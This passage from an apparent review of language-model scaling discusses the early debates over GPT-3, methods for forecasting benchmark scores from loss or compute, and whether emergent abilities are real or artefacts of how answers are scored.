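He also offers an explanation for the late, steep rise in arithmetic ability. A network first learns shortcuts, such as memorised sums, because they are easy to represent. As the text becomes larger and more varied, the table of memorised answers has to keep growing, until learning a general method of addition becomes the simplest way to predict the text. This explanation is post hoc, because it doesn't specify the model size at which the general method becomes simpler, and it would have fitted a rise at 1 billion or 10 trillion parameters equally well.

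The blogger nostalgebraist, or nost, by contrast, called GPT-3 "a disappointing paper". Larger models had been doing better for two years, and GPT-2's scores had risen with size, so nost would have expected better scores again. Nost would also have expected models fine-tuned on a task to stay well ahead of models given only a prompt, as most of them did. The complaint was mainly about the evidence. Nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, later explained that a disappointing paper is not the same as a disappointing model, and that few-shot tests may greatly understate what a model knows.

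Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that GPT-3 had confirmed a prediction that was already familiar but that nobody had tested. Nost accepted this description, so the two differ only on how much a successful test of a familiar idea is worth, which depends on how likely the test was to fail. Gwern had expected the gains to dwindle and Bisk's group had argued in print against going further, so failure was a real possibility and Kokotajlo's reading seems the better one. His reading doesn't apply to the details, however. Another participant in the debate told nost that expecting trends to continue "to some (unknown) degree" was a trivial prediction, and that nobody could have drawn the curves for the individual tests. Four forecasts based on GPT-2's LAMBADA scores ranged from 79% to 96%, which supports this point.

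In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalls that people first scoffed at GPT-3 as a waste, because so large a model had brought only moderate gains. Within half a year, he says, researchers were claiming they had predicted the result all along, and by 2022 it seemed so obvious as to be boring. This is weak evidence of how common such hindsight was, since Gwern names no one who changed their story and had taken a side in the argument. But he recorded his own surprise in 2020, when admitting it did not make him look far-sighted.

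### Were the abilities new?

Gwern and nost disagree about whether GPT-3 could do qualitatively new things. Gwern thinks learning from examples was new, while nost thinks larger models mostly do more reliably what small ones already do. According to nost, a few-shot test can't show otherwise because it measures both how well the model works out which task the examples illustrate and how well it performs that task. Larger models improve at both, and readers tend to attribute the whole gain to better performance of the task.

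Nost's main evidence is a comparison with BERT-Large, a model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tests, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task in the prompt, and BERT-Large averaged 69.0 after fine-tuning on the tests' own training questions. A model evidently didn't need 175 billion parameters to learn the skills these tests require. According to nost, either GPT-3 was far more capable than the prompts revealed or most of its size was wasted, and nobody knew which.

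This argument is strong against treating a high SuperGLUE score as proof of a new ability. It is weaker as a criticism of GPT-3's learning from examples, since BERT-Large had 125,000 training questions and had to change its parameters to use them. Nost also corrected the argument in November 2021, after reading about a method that adjusts the prompt automatically. That method had made GPT models about as good as BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE, which suggests that earlier results with poor prompts had understated the GPT models' abilities. Nost knew of no such results for models as large as GPT-3.

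In 2020 the two sides also read the same graphs differently. Nost saw many few-shot curves that had nearly flattened by 175 billion parameters and others too noisy to interpret. A critic saw sudden improvement in about eight of them, including those for arithmetic, symbol removal, ANLI and CB, a test of whether one statement follows from another. Checking the sampling error settles some of these cases. The CB scores are all multiples of 1/56, so the test evidently had 56 questions. The rise from 66% to 82% at the last increase in model size amounts to nine questions, which could be luck. On the hardest part of ANLI, GPT-3 closed almost half of a 15-point gap between guessing and the best system. Brown and colleagues put the standard deviation at 1.2 points, so that improvement is real, and the improvement in arithmetic is even clearer.

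In 2020, Nost had listed arithmetic among the basic abilities that appear only at very large scale, which is hard to reconcile with the later view that scale adds no fundamentally new strengths. If 2% accuracy on two-digit addition counts as a weak form of the skill that yields 100%, then almost any ability counts as already present, and the view rules out very little. To settle the question, someone would have to fine-tune the small models on arithmetic and see whether a few examples were enough to bring out the skill. Brown and colleagues left fine-tuning to later work.

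### Was the measure chosen afterwards?

A later exchange, in November 2021, was about which measure of progress to extrapolate. One participant had plotted the best perplexity on Penn Treebank over the years and found GPT-3 only one or two years ahead of the trend, so he thought the result was largely predictable. Gwern replied that this was the wrong question, because nobody could say which perplexity would bring few-shot learning or programming. Gwern added that people had chosen this measure, out of thousands in the literature, after seeing that it worked.

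The last charge, that the measure was chosen afterwards, is partly right. If an analyst picks Penn Treebank in 2021 because its curve is smooth, the smoothness is no evidence that anyone foresaw GPT-3. But Kaplan and colleagues chose loss before GPT-3's results came out, and they had good reason to, since training minimises loss. The claim that loss fell as forecast therefore withstands the charge, but the inference that GPT-3's abilities were predictable does not, because nobody had published a way to convert loss into abilities.

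Gwern's opponents replied, fairly, that their failure to forecast arithmetic did not refute the theory that one should extrapolate the trends. They pointed to a Google chatbot whose replies had improved almost linearly in human ratings as perplexity fell, and they invited the other side to name an ability that would jump in future and bet on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who shared Gwern's doubts, answered that such milestones are much easier to identify in hindsight. That may be so, but it applies to both sides, since people who expect jumps but cannot say where have not predicted arithmetic any more than people who expect smooth curves.

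### A forecast from March 2019

On 21 March 2019, five weeks after GPT-2 came out, a member of an online forum wrote down guesses about its successor, and later marked them against the GPT-3 paper. The marks in the table are slightly stricter than the member's own.

| Question | Guess in March 2019 | Outcome | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will it appear? | 2020 | May 2020 | Right |
| Will OpenAI build and publicise it? | Not publicly known until 2021; others may release open versions first | OpenAI published it in 2020 | Wrong |
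| How much text? | 400 gigabytes | 570 gigabytes of web pages, plus other collections | Close, but with no stated margin |
| What other data? | Pictures, but no audio or video | Text only | Wrong on pictures, right on audio and video |
| What will it do? | Translate, turn text into pictures and pictures into text, at 70% of human performance | Translates, but has no pictures | Wrong on pictures; nobody can mark the 70% |
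| How many parameters? | 100 billion to a trillion | 175 billion | Right |
| How much compute? | "No idea" | Thousands of petaflop/s-days | No forecast |

The forecaster marked the guess about the amount of text as true, without qualification, and quoted a passage that gives both 570 gigabytes and 400 billion tokens. The guess was 400 gigabytes, so it shares only the digits of the token count.

The parameter count is the most impressive part of the forecast. The range is wide, but someone who expected OpenAI to repeat the roughly tenfold step from GPT to GPT-2 would have guessed about 15 billion, far below that range. The guess about pictures failed because OpenAI was reportedly working on a system trained on images as well as text, and the forecaster assumed that this would be GPT-3. That mistake has little to do with scaling. One reply suggested forecasting results instead of designs, for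 example that some model would write news articles at a human level. That forecast would have done fairly well. Brown and colleagues asked people whether short news articles were written by a person or a model, and people answered correctly 76% of the time for the smallest model's articles and 52% of the time for GPT-3's.

Most of the March 2019 predictions were about what OpenAI would build, so the correct ones are evidence of insight into the company's plans more than into the effects of size. The only ability correctly predicted was translation, which GPT-2 had already attempted. The list did not include learning from examples or arithmetic.

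## Predicting task scores from loss

When GPT-3 came out, nobody had published a way to convert loss into scores on particular tasks. Researchers have since built several, most with two steps. The first step forecasts a model's loss from its size and training data, or from its training compute. The second converts that loss into a score, using a curve fitted to smaller models. Tests of these two-step methods provide most of the evidence on the score claim, that scores on known tasks rise predictably with scale.

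### From compute to loss to score

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, describe the method in full. For the first step they reuse the 2022 formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, but fit it to the task loss, which is a model's loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions. For the second step they use an S-shaped curve:

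score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the task loss, b is the score a model gets by guessing, and a is the most it can gain above that. L₀ is the loss at which the curve is steepest, and k sets how steep it is. The shape makes sense because a model with a high task loss can only guess, while one with a very low loss is nearly always right and has little left to gain.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. A benchmark offers four answers to each question, so guessing scores 25%. A laboratory trains some small models and fits these two curves, with c standing for training compute in units of 10²⁰ FLOP:

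task loss = 0.4 + 0.8 × c^(−0.15)

score = 25 + 75 / (1 + e^(10 × (task loss − 0.8)))

| Training compute (FLOP) | Forecast task loss | Forecast score | Score if the true loss is 0.04 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.20 | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| 10²¹ | 0.97 | 36.9% | 33.5% |
| 10²² | 0.80 | 62.3% | 54.9% |
| 10²³ | 0.68 | 82.1% | 76.1% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.60 | 91.0% | 87.3% |

The same error in the loss produces an error of less than half a point in the score at the bottom of the curve and more than 7 points in the middle. At 10²² FLOP, an error of about 5% in the loss becomes an error of about 13% in the score. Forecasts are also most useful in the middle of the curve, because scores change fastest there.

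The second curve can be wrong too. If the laboratory had trained no model with more than 10²¹ FLOP, it would have seen only scores between 26% and 37%, at the bottom of the S-shaped curve, and would have had to guess where the curve steepens and levels off. Bhagia and colleagues guard against this by adding an artificial data point at which the loss is zero and the score is perfect.

The researchers tested the method on two versions of OLMo 2, an openly published language model, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Training the ladder's 16 small models took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two large ones. On four of eight multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, the forecasts for both large models were within 2 points of the actual scores. The average error across all eight was about 4 points.

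Errors grew between the steps on some benchmarks and shrank on others. For the smaller OLMo model on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, a 7.0% error in the predicted loss became a 16.9% error in the predicted score, though the second curve may have contributed. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, an 11.7% error in the loss became only a 4.2% error in the score. Errors in the two steps can also cancel, so an accurate score forecast doesn't show that both steps worked. On WinoGrande, a pronoun test that the team left out of the eight because its results were noisy, the second curve was off by 23.7% when given the true loss, but the full forecast was off by only 8.9%.

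This was a back-test, since the team compared several versions of the method by how well they matched the large models' scores. One version replaced the task loss with the loss on ordinary web text. For the smaller OLMo model, that cut the error on ARC-Challenge from 16.9% to 1.4%, but for the larger one it raised the error on MMLU from 0.7% to 5.0%. A researcher who picked the better version for each benchmark afterwards would get small errors, but these would be little evidence that the method can predict scores in advance. Bhagia and colleagues also found that the more a small model's task loss fluctuated near the end of its training, the worse the forecast for the large model tended to be, with a correlation of 0.82 across ten benchmarks. Researchers can measure this fluctuation beforehand and use it as a warning sign.

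Researchers have not settled whether two steps are better than one. When Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict scores directly from model size and data, their average error was more than 30 points. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports the opposite result, with curves that run directly from compute to score extrapolating better than the two-step method. The two-step method often fitted the smaller models more closely but, as in other cases, the closer fit did not bring better predictions for larger models. The paper's explanation is that errors compound between the steps. The two teams used different formulas for the single step, which may account for their disagreement.

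### Averages are easier than single tasks

Bhagia and colleagues tested forecasts within one family of models. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) summarises Owen's back-tests, which cover many families. Owen collected results for models of 36 sizes from 11 architectures, whose training compute varied by a factor of 100,000. He used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss, then fitted S-curves to the weaker models and checked them against the stronger ones.

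Extrapolating the curve to ten times more compute gave an average error of 6 percentage points for overall scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from a larger collection called BIG-Bench. The error grew with longer extrapolations. On the invented curve above, a tenfold increase in compute adds 25 points at one stage and 9 at another, so a 6-point error leaves the forecast useful at the first stage but poor at the second. Epoch AI also found it hard to forecast far ahead when all the models used to fit the curve scored badly.

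Individual BIG-Bench tasks were less predictable. The prediction error was below 10% for more than half of them but far larger for some, especially multiple-choice tasks. Even so, the curves predicted scores clearly better than chance or a simple guess based on each task's average score.

An average is easier to predict for two reasons. First, errors on individual tasks partly cancel. If 25 tasks each have a typical error of 10 points and the errors are independent, the error in their average is about 2 points. The benefit is smaller in practice because a mistake in the loss affects every task. Second, averaging hides jumps. Imagine 20 tasks, each of which goes from 0% to 100% at a different model size. The average rises in steps of 5 points and looks nearly smooth, so a forecaster could extend it accurately without knowing which task models would learn next. Success with averages therefore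 supports the score claim for averages but is weak evidence for the new-ability claim.

In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), Gadre and colleagues found a similar regularity. They plotted the average error over many benchmarks against loss on web text, and the points followed a simple curve:

average error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

The three constants ε, k and γ are fitted to the data. Gadre and colleagues measured performance on 46 tasks and published their results, so others could check whether the tasks were as predictable individually as they were together.

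### How often a single task follows the curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, sorted the 46 tasks by how their scores changed with loss. Only 18 (39%) closely followed a linear trend, meaning that scores fall on a straight line when plotted against a fixed transformation of the loss, such as the exponential in the formula above. Scores on the other 28 were noisy, showed no trend, rose and then fell, got worse as loss improved, or stayed flat before rising steeply.

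The 39% is the share of tasks that fit a straight line. The other 61% is not the failure rate of the two-step method, because some tasks with a late, steep rise might fit the S-curve that Owen and Bhagia's team used. Lourie, Hu and Cho reasonably leave those tasks out because such a curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat part. They also acknowledge that better techniques might make more tasks predictable, and that the studies they drew on could share unknown biases.

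Their other findings are more damaging because they concern choices that look harmless. To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure every model's loss on the same text, and the conclusions changed depending on which text they used. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the sensible continuation of a passage, models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, C4 appeared to be the much better training text. On CoQA, RedPajama looked better by one measure and C4 by the other.

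Small differences in the test itself mattered as well. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, by Magnusson and colleagues, and three of the ten showed a different trend there:

- CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in the results from Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean curve in the second study. Gadre and colleagues had offered fewer answer choices per question.
- BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study, because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. A trend emerged over the wider range in the first.
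- MMLU scores rose in both, but with very different amounts of noise and differently shaped curves.

The BoolQ result also suggests that some of the 28 irregular tasks would look more regular with a wider range of models. But forecasters still have a problem, because the same benchmark can look predictable or unpredictable depending on details that are rarely published with the score.

### Equal loss on equal data

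Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, seem to contradict this. They compared more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and concluded that models trained on the same data to the same loss will perform almost equally well on benchmarks. Their models included Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, a different architecture that passes information along in a running summary instead of using attention. The table shows some of their results for models with about 420 million parameters after 8 billion tokens of training, and lower is better throughout.

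| Architecture | Training text | Average loss on ordinary text | Average loss on five benchmarks | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| Mamba | The Pile (a mix of sources) | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |
| Llama | The Pile | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |
| Mamba | C4 (general web pages) | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
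| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |

Changing the architecture moved the average benchmark loss by at most 0.16, while changing the training text moved it by as much as 0.87, even between two Mamba models with nearly the same loss on ordinary text. The models trained on The Pile had the lowest loss on ordinary text, but those trained on educational pages did far better on the benchmarks. Model size, the length of text a model could take in, and the settings of the training program barely affected the relation between the two losses.

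The similar results from two very different designs support the premise that a model must acquire the skills in its text to reach a lower loss. But they also make the transformer look less special. An architecture may determine how much compute a model needs to reach a given loss, while the text mostly determines how well a model with that loss performs on a given task. The evidence is limited because the models the team trained were small and all used conventional training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues mention one unusual method, adding layers to the network during training, that changed how loss translated into accuracy.

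Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, confirm that data matters. They trained two series of models with the same architecture and sources of text, but mixed the sources in different proportions. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and BIG-Bench Hard. Ge and colleagues think average loss predicts scores poorly because it treats every token as equally important. They learned a weight for each token from the benchmark scores of existing models, and the weighted loss tracked scores much better than the plain average. The plain average had the same weakness with GPT-2's French, where a skill could be ruined with almost no effect on average loss.

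The findings of Mayilvahanan's team and of Lourie, Hu and Cho can both be true, because models with equal loss can have equal ability even if nobody can predict what the ability at a lower loss will be. Suppose scores on some task rise as the loss falls to 3.0, drop as it falls further to 2.8, and then rise again. Every model trained on the same text might follow this path, so any two models with a loss of 2.9 would have equal scores. But a researcher who had seen only models with losses above 3.0 would wrongly expect the score to keep rising.

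Another difference is that Lourie, Hu and Cho studied benchmark scores, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied the loss on correct answers, which is smoother. In one example from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, Mamba's loss on ARC-Challenge followed the expected curve closely although its accuracy never rose above chance. So their results show that models with equal loss on the same data assign similar probabilities to correct answers, but not that the models have the same abilities. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) raises this objection to task losses in general, and adds that task losses need a closed set of answers. This requirement rules out many tasks people want models to do, such as writing a report.

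### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

A model can assign more probability to the right answer and still get more questions wrong. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain how this happens by following the calculation from loss to score.

The calculation starts with the probability the model gives the text of the correct answer, out of everything it might have written. The next step keeps only the listed answers and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The model scores 1 if the correct answer has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. Unlike the first probability, the rescaled probability and the score also depend on the probabilities the model gives the wrong answers.

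The loss on the correct answer doesn't determine whether a model chooses it. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four answers a probability of 0.4, for a loss of 0.92. The model is right if the other 0.6 is split evenly among the wrong answers, but wrong if one of them gets all of it. The score can even fall as the loss falls. If a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.01 to 0.04, the loss on that answer falls from 4.6 to 3.2. But if it also raises the probability of the most likely wrong answer from 0.005 to 0.05, it gets wrong a question that the smaller model got right.

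Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured the correlation between the model's result and training compute. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was the log-probability of the correct answer. That share fell to about 40% when the probability was rescaled over the listed answers, and fell further when the result was marked right or wrong. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. Replacing right-or-wrong marks with the Brier score, which gives partial credit for probabilities, did not restore the correlation lost in rescaling.

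Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't cancel over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong answer to another affects the mark only when one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer. The average probability of wrong answers is therefore little help in predicting the score. They found that larger models tend to give more probability to both the correct answer and the listed wrong ones, presumably because they get better at recognising what an answer should look like. But for a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

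This explains why Owen's errors were worst on multiple-choice tasks, but it has not yet produced better forecasts. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest also predicting the wrong answers for each question, but leave open whether this can be done. Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler version, a task loss that takes the wrong answers into account, but it raised the forecasting error for the larger OLMo model on MMLU from 0.7% to 20.2%. Their success with the plain task loss shows that a benchmark's total score can follow a smooth curve in one family of models even when scores on single questions are erratic.

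### Forecasts from models that score near zero

The S-curve is least useful when every small model fails, because scores of zero give no slope to extend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by helping the models. They put part of a worked solution in the prompt, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or they combine the model's next-token predictions with those of a stronger model. More help raises the score smoothly, much as more compute does, so they fit one S-shaped surface to both and use it to forecast the score of a large model with no help.

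The main example uses GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, and a series of models called Delphi. Without help, the Delphi models scored near zero until about 10²² FLOP, but when shown half the words of the solution, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%. A surface fitted to models of at most 10²⁰ FLOP predicted the score of a model with a thousand times more compute to within 3 points. The larger model scored 25.9%, and an ordinary curve fitted to the same smaller models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and three hard benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

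These are back-tests, and the GSM8K forecast relied on a stronger model that had the solutions in its prompt. They are still an important advance for the score claim because they suggest that models can make measurable progress while still scoring zero. They give less support to the new-ability claim, because someone has to choose the task and write out solutions before van Adrichem and colleagues can forecast when models will solve it.

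Another response is to stop fitting simple curves. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no single family of formulas covers tasks whose scores improve, level off and get worse. Instead, a neural network is trained to predict later scores from earlier ones and the loss on individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-curves. This clear improvement came from treating the irregular shapes described by Lourie, Hu and Cho as normal. However, the forecast no longer comes from a stated law, so its success does less to explain why scores rise with scale.

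### A few common factors

While all these methods start from loss or compute, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), start from benchmark scores. They gathered the results of 77 public models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, mathematics, programming, and pronoun puzzles in several languages. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of the scores that capture the most variation between models.

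The first component explains nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explain about 97%. The first gives positive weight to all eight benchmarks, so Ruan and colleagues call it general capability. The second, which they call reasoning, is high for models that do better at mathematics and programming than their common-sense scores suggest. The third mostly reflects programming. Similarly, Ilić had earlier attributed 85% of the variation on two leaderboards to one factor, and Burnell and colleagues had attributed 82% of the variation on another collection to three factors.

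Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The fits look excellent, but some are based on very few models, and Llama-2's perfect fit comes from only three. The slopes differed greatly between families. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.52 to the first component for Llama-2 and 0.13 for OPT, an older family. A forecast based on compute alone therefore needs a separate line for each family.

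Ruan and colleagues used the components to predict other scores. They fitted an S-curve to the weaker models' scores and checked it on the stronger models. The table shows the typical error on four BIG-Bench tasks for which other researchers had described the ability as appearing abruptly. These errors are converted from the mean squared errors that Ruan and colleagues reported.

| Task | Typical error when predicting from compute | Typical error when predicting from the components |
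|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 points | 6 points |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 points | 6 points |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 points | 11 points |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 points | 10 points |

Ruan and colleagues also predicted how much models would gain on GSM8K from writing out their reasoning, and how well GPT-4 would do on two benchmarks for agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps. The typical error for the strongest models was 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6 points on AgentBoard, though GPT-4 was the only model in the AgentBoard test. Their curves later worked well for 20 models released after publication.

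These are predictions of some scores from other scores. To place a new model on the curve, a researcher needs its standard benchmark results, so the model usually has to exist already. Predicting the scores before training would also require the line from compute to the components, which depends on the model family. The results are therefore good evidence that abilities are related, but weaker evidence that researchers can forecast them from scale.

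### Do common factors show generality?

The first component comes closest to measuring the generality claim, that scale widens the range of tasks a model can do. It rises with compute in every model family that Ruan and colleagues examined, and it covers tests as different as programming and common sense. If scaling had improved models at only one kind of task, no such component would have explained 80% of the variance. This counts against the view that larger models only accumulate separate tricks.

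But scores can be correlated without a general ability behind them. Among schoolchildren of different ages, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age. The 77 models range from very small to very large, and the makers of large models usually have more and better text, and more experience. Each of these could raise several scores independently. A better test would compare models with the same compute and data, to see whether those better at mathematics are also better at everything else.

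Developers could also produce a common factor by preparing their models for the tests. All eight benchmarks are public, and developers care about their results. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that training on test tasks can make scores look more predictable, and notes that post-training can shift scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute. Ruan and colleagues removed part of this problem by using models without instruction tuning for their main analysis, but they acknowledge that their method doesn't account for leaked test questions.

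A more basic problem is that the 80% measures only how much of the variation between models on eight chosen tests the first component explains. If Ruan and colleagues had added a ninth test that all 77 models failed completely, its scores would not have varied, and the first component would still have explained nearly 80% of the variance. For example, no GPT-3 model could reverse the letters of a word, and a benchmark of such tasks would not have affected this analysis. The analysis can also leave out almost all the variation on a test where models do differ. The multilingual puzzles have most of their weight on the fifth component, and Ruan and colleagues kept only three components.

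The agent benchmarks are better evidence of generality because they were not among the eight tests and require a different kind of work. But to predict scores on each one, Ruan and colleagues first had to fit a curve to weaker models' scores on that same benchmark. The fitted weights for each ability differed greatly between the two benchmarks. On AgentBench, general knowledge as measured by MMLU counted almost as much as programming, while mathematics had a slightly negative weight. On AgentBoard, mathematics counted heavily and MMLU hardly at all. Some of this difference may be noise, since the underlying scores are correlated and there were few models to fit. Still, someone who had results only for AgentBench could not have worked out which abilities would matter on AgentBoard, and no weights can be fitted for a task on which no model has been tested.

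## Abilities that appear abruptly or get worse with size

Extending a curve from small models to large ones assumes that the curve keeps its shape. On some tasks, however, all the small models do no better than chance and then a larger one suddenly succeeds. On others, scores fall as models grow. The sudden successes are the main evidence against the claim that scaling one architecture yields the new abilities predicted.

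### What "emergent" means

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Scores on tasks that test such an ability stay near chance as training compute increases, then rise well above chance.

GPT-3 and Chinchilla both scored at chance on WiC, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI suspected that GPT-3 failed because its design uses only the text to the left of each token, and they suggested training a model of similar size that uses the text on both sides. Google's PaLM also used only the text to the left. Its version with 62 billion parameters showed no clear gain, but the version with 540 billion, which took about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, scored well above chance. Scaling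 up the left-only design therefore produced the ability without the change that Brown and colleagues had suggested.

The size at which an ability appears also varies between model families, so parameter count alone is not enough to predict when an ability will appear, just as it is not enough to predict loss. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 rose above chance at 13 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA at 68 billion. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than chance, while GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training text and design details, such as splitting numbers into digits, may explain the differences.

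Such jumps can occur while the loss curve stays smooth because a single task, like French for GPT-2, barely affects the average loss. Ganguli and colleagues think a company can justify paying for a larger model because its loss is predictable, but cannot tell beforehand which abilities, useful or harmful, the model will have.

Some examples of abrupt improvement are stronger evidence than others. DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. But those sizes are almost 50 times apart, so the score may have climbed steadily in between. A series of Google models that write programs provides better evidence of a sudden change, though a smaller one. The share of programs that worked rose from 6% to 13% when model size roughly doubled, from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very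 small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

### The objection that the metric makes the jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers mark answers. Suppose an answer is 10 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, then

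chance that the whole answer is right = p¹⁰

average number of wrong tokens = 10 × (1 − p)

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 82% |

The model makes half as many errors in the third row as in the first, but its score is only 10 points higher. From the third row to the last, the score rises by 71 points. A plot of whole answers alone would therefore show a sudden new ability, even though a count of wrong tokens would show steady progress.

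A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model that gets 0.6% of answers right will more often than not get none right on a test of 100 questions, so it appears to lack the ability. Gaps between model sizes have a similar effect. A researcher who tested only the models in the second and last rows would see a leap from 3% to 82%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by having four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only fully correct answers counted, accuracy on longer answers jumped at the largest model. Scores for the same outputs improved smoothly with model size under edit distance, which counts the tokens one must add, delete or change to reach the right answer. After writing more test questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as the formula implies,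 though the researchers acknowledge that errors aren't independent.

The extra questions are the most convincing evidence, because they show an ability where earlier tests had recorded none. The smooth curves are weaker evidence, because no model was tested between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and a real jump anywhere in that 26-fold gap would have looked like a gentle slope.

The team also examined published results from BIG-Bench, whose tasks use 39 main metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, jumps occurred under only 4 of these metrics. More than 92% of the jumps occurred under two of them, which measure whether the model's top choice was the right option and whether its output matched the answer exactly. The 92% would be weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics anyway. Rescoring the same tasks with a different metric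 avoids this problem. When the researchers took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice scores had jumped and rescored them with the continuous Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports jumps produced on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. Small networks learned to compress and rebuild photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as network size increased. Counting only the photographs with error below a chosen cutoff made the larger networks seem to acquire the skill abruptly. This proves that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created the jumps seen in language models.

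Schaeffer and colleagues argue that some reported emergent abilities are probably artefacts of the analysis, but they do not claim that language models cannot have such abilities. They also warn that a search across many tasks, metrics and model families will turn up a few jumps by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which multiply to some 88,000 combinations, though the researchers put the number nearer a million.

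Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores stayed flat. They thought this explanation incomplete because scores also jumped on classification tasks, which have no long answers in which small errors can accumulate, and because they could not tell from a smooth loss where scores would start to rise.

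### Thresholds that survive a change of metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted benchmark scores against loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text, saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks. Models of different sizes scored nearly the same when their losses were equal.

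On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and the GSM8K arithmetic word problems in English and Chinese), every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to improve. Du and colleagues think these four tests are harder. The unfamiliar format of exam questions probably doesn't explain the delay, because scores rose from the start on RACE, a reading test that also uses multiple-choice questions with worked examples in the prompt.

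To answer the objection about metrics, they scored MMLU and C-Eval again with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The probability stayed at chance until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this improvement did not reflect knowledge. On a test with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages a Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, but it has learned no more about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model can tell right answers from wrong ones, and no model achieved that above the threshold.

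They apply the same reasoning to LaMDA's smooth Brier curves. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided the scores by the number of options, as the values suggest, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four tasks shown. The division is a conjecture, but the general point is sound. Schaeffer's later work on multiple-choice tests supports it by showing how much a score depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

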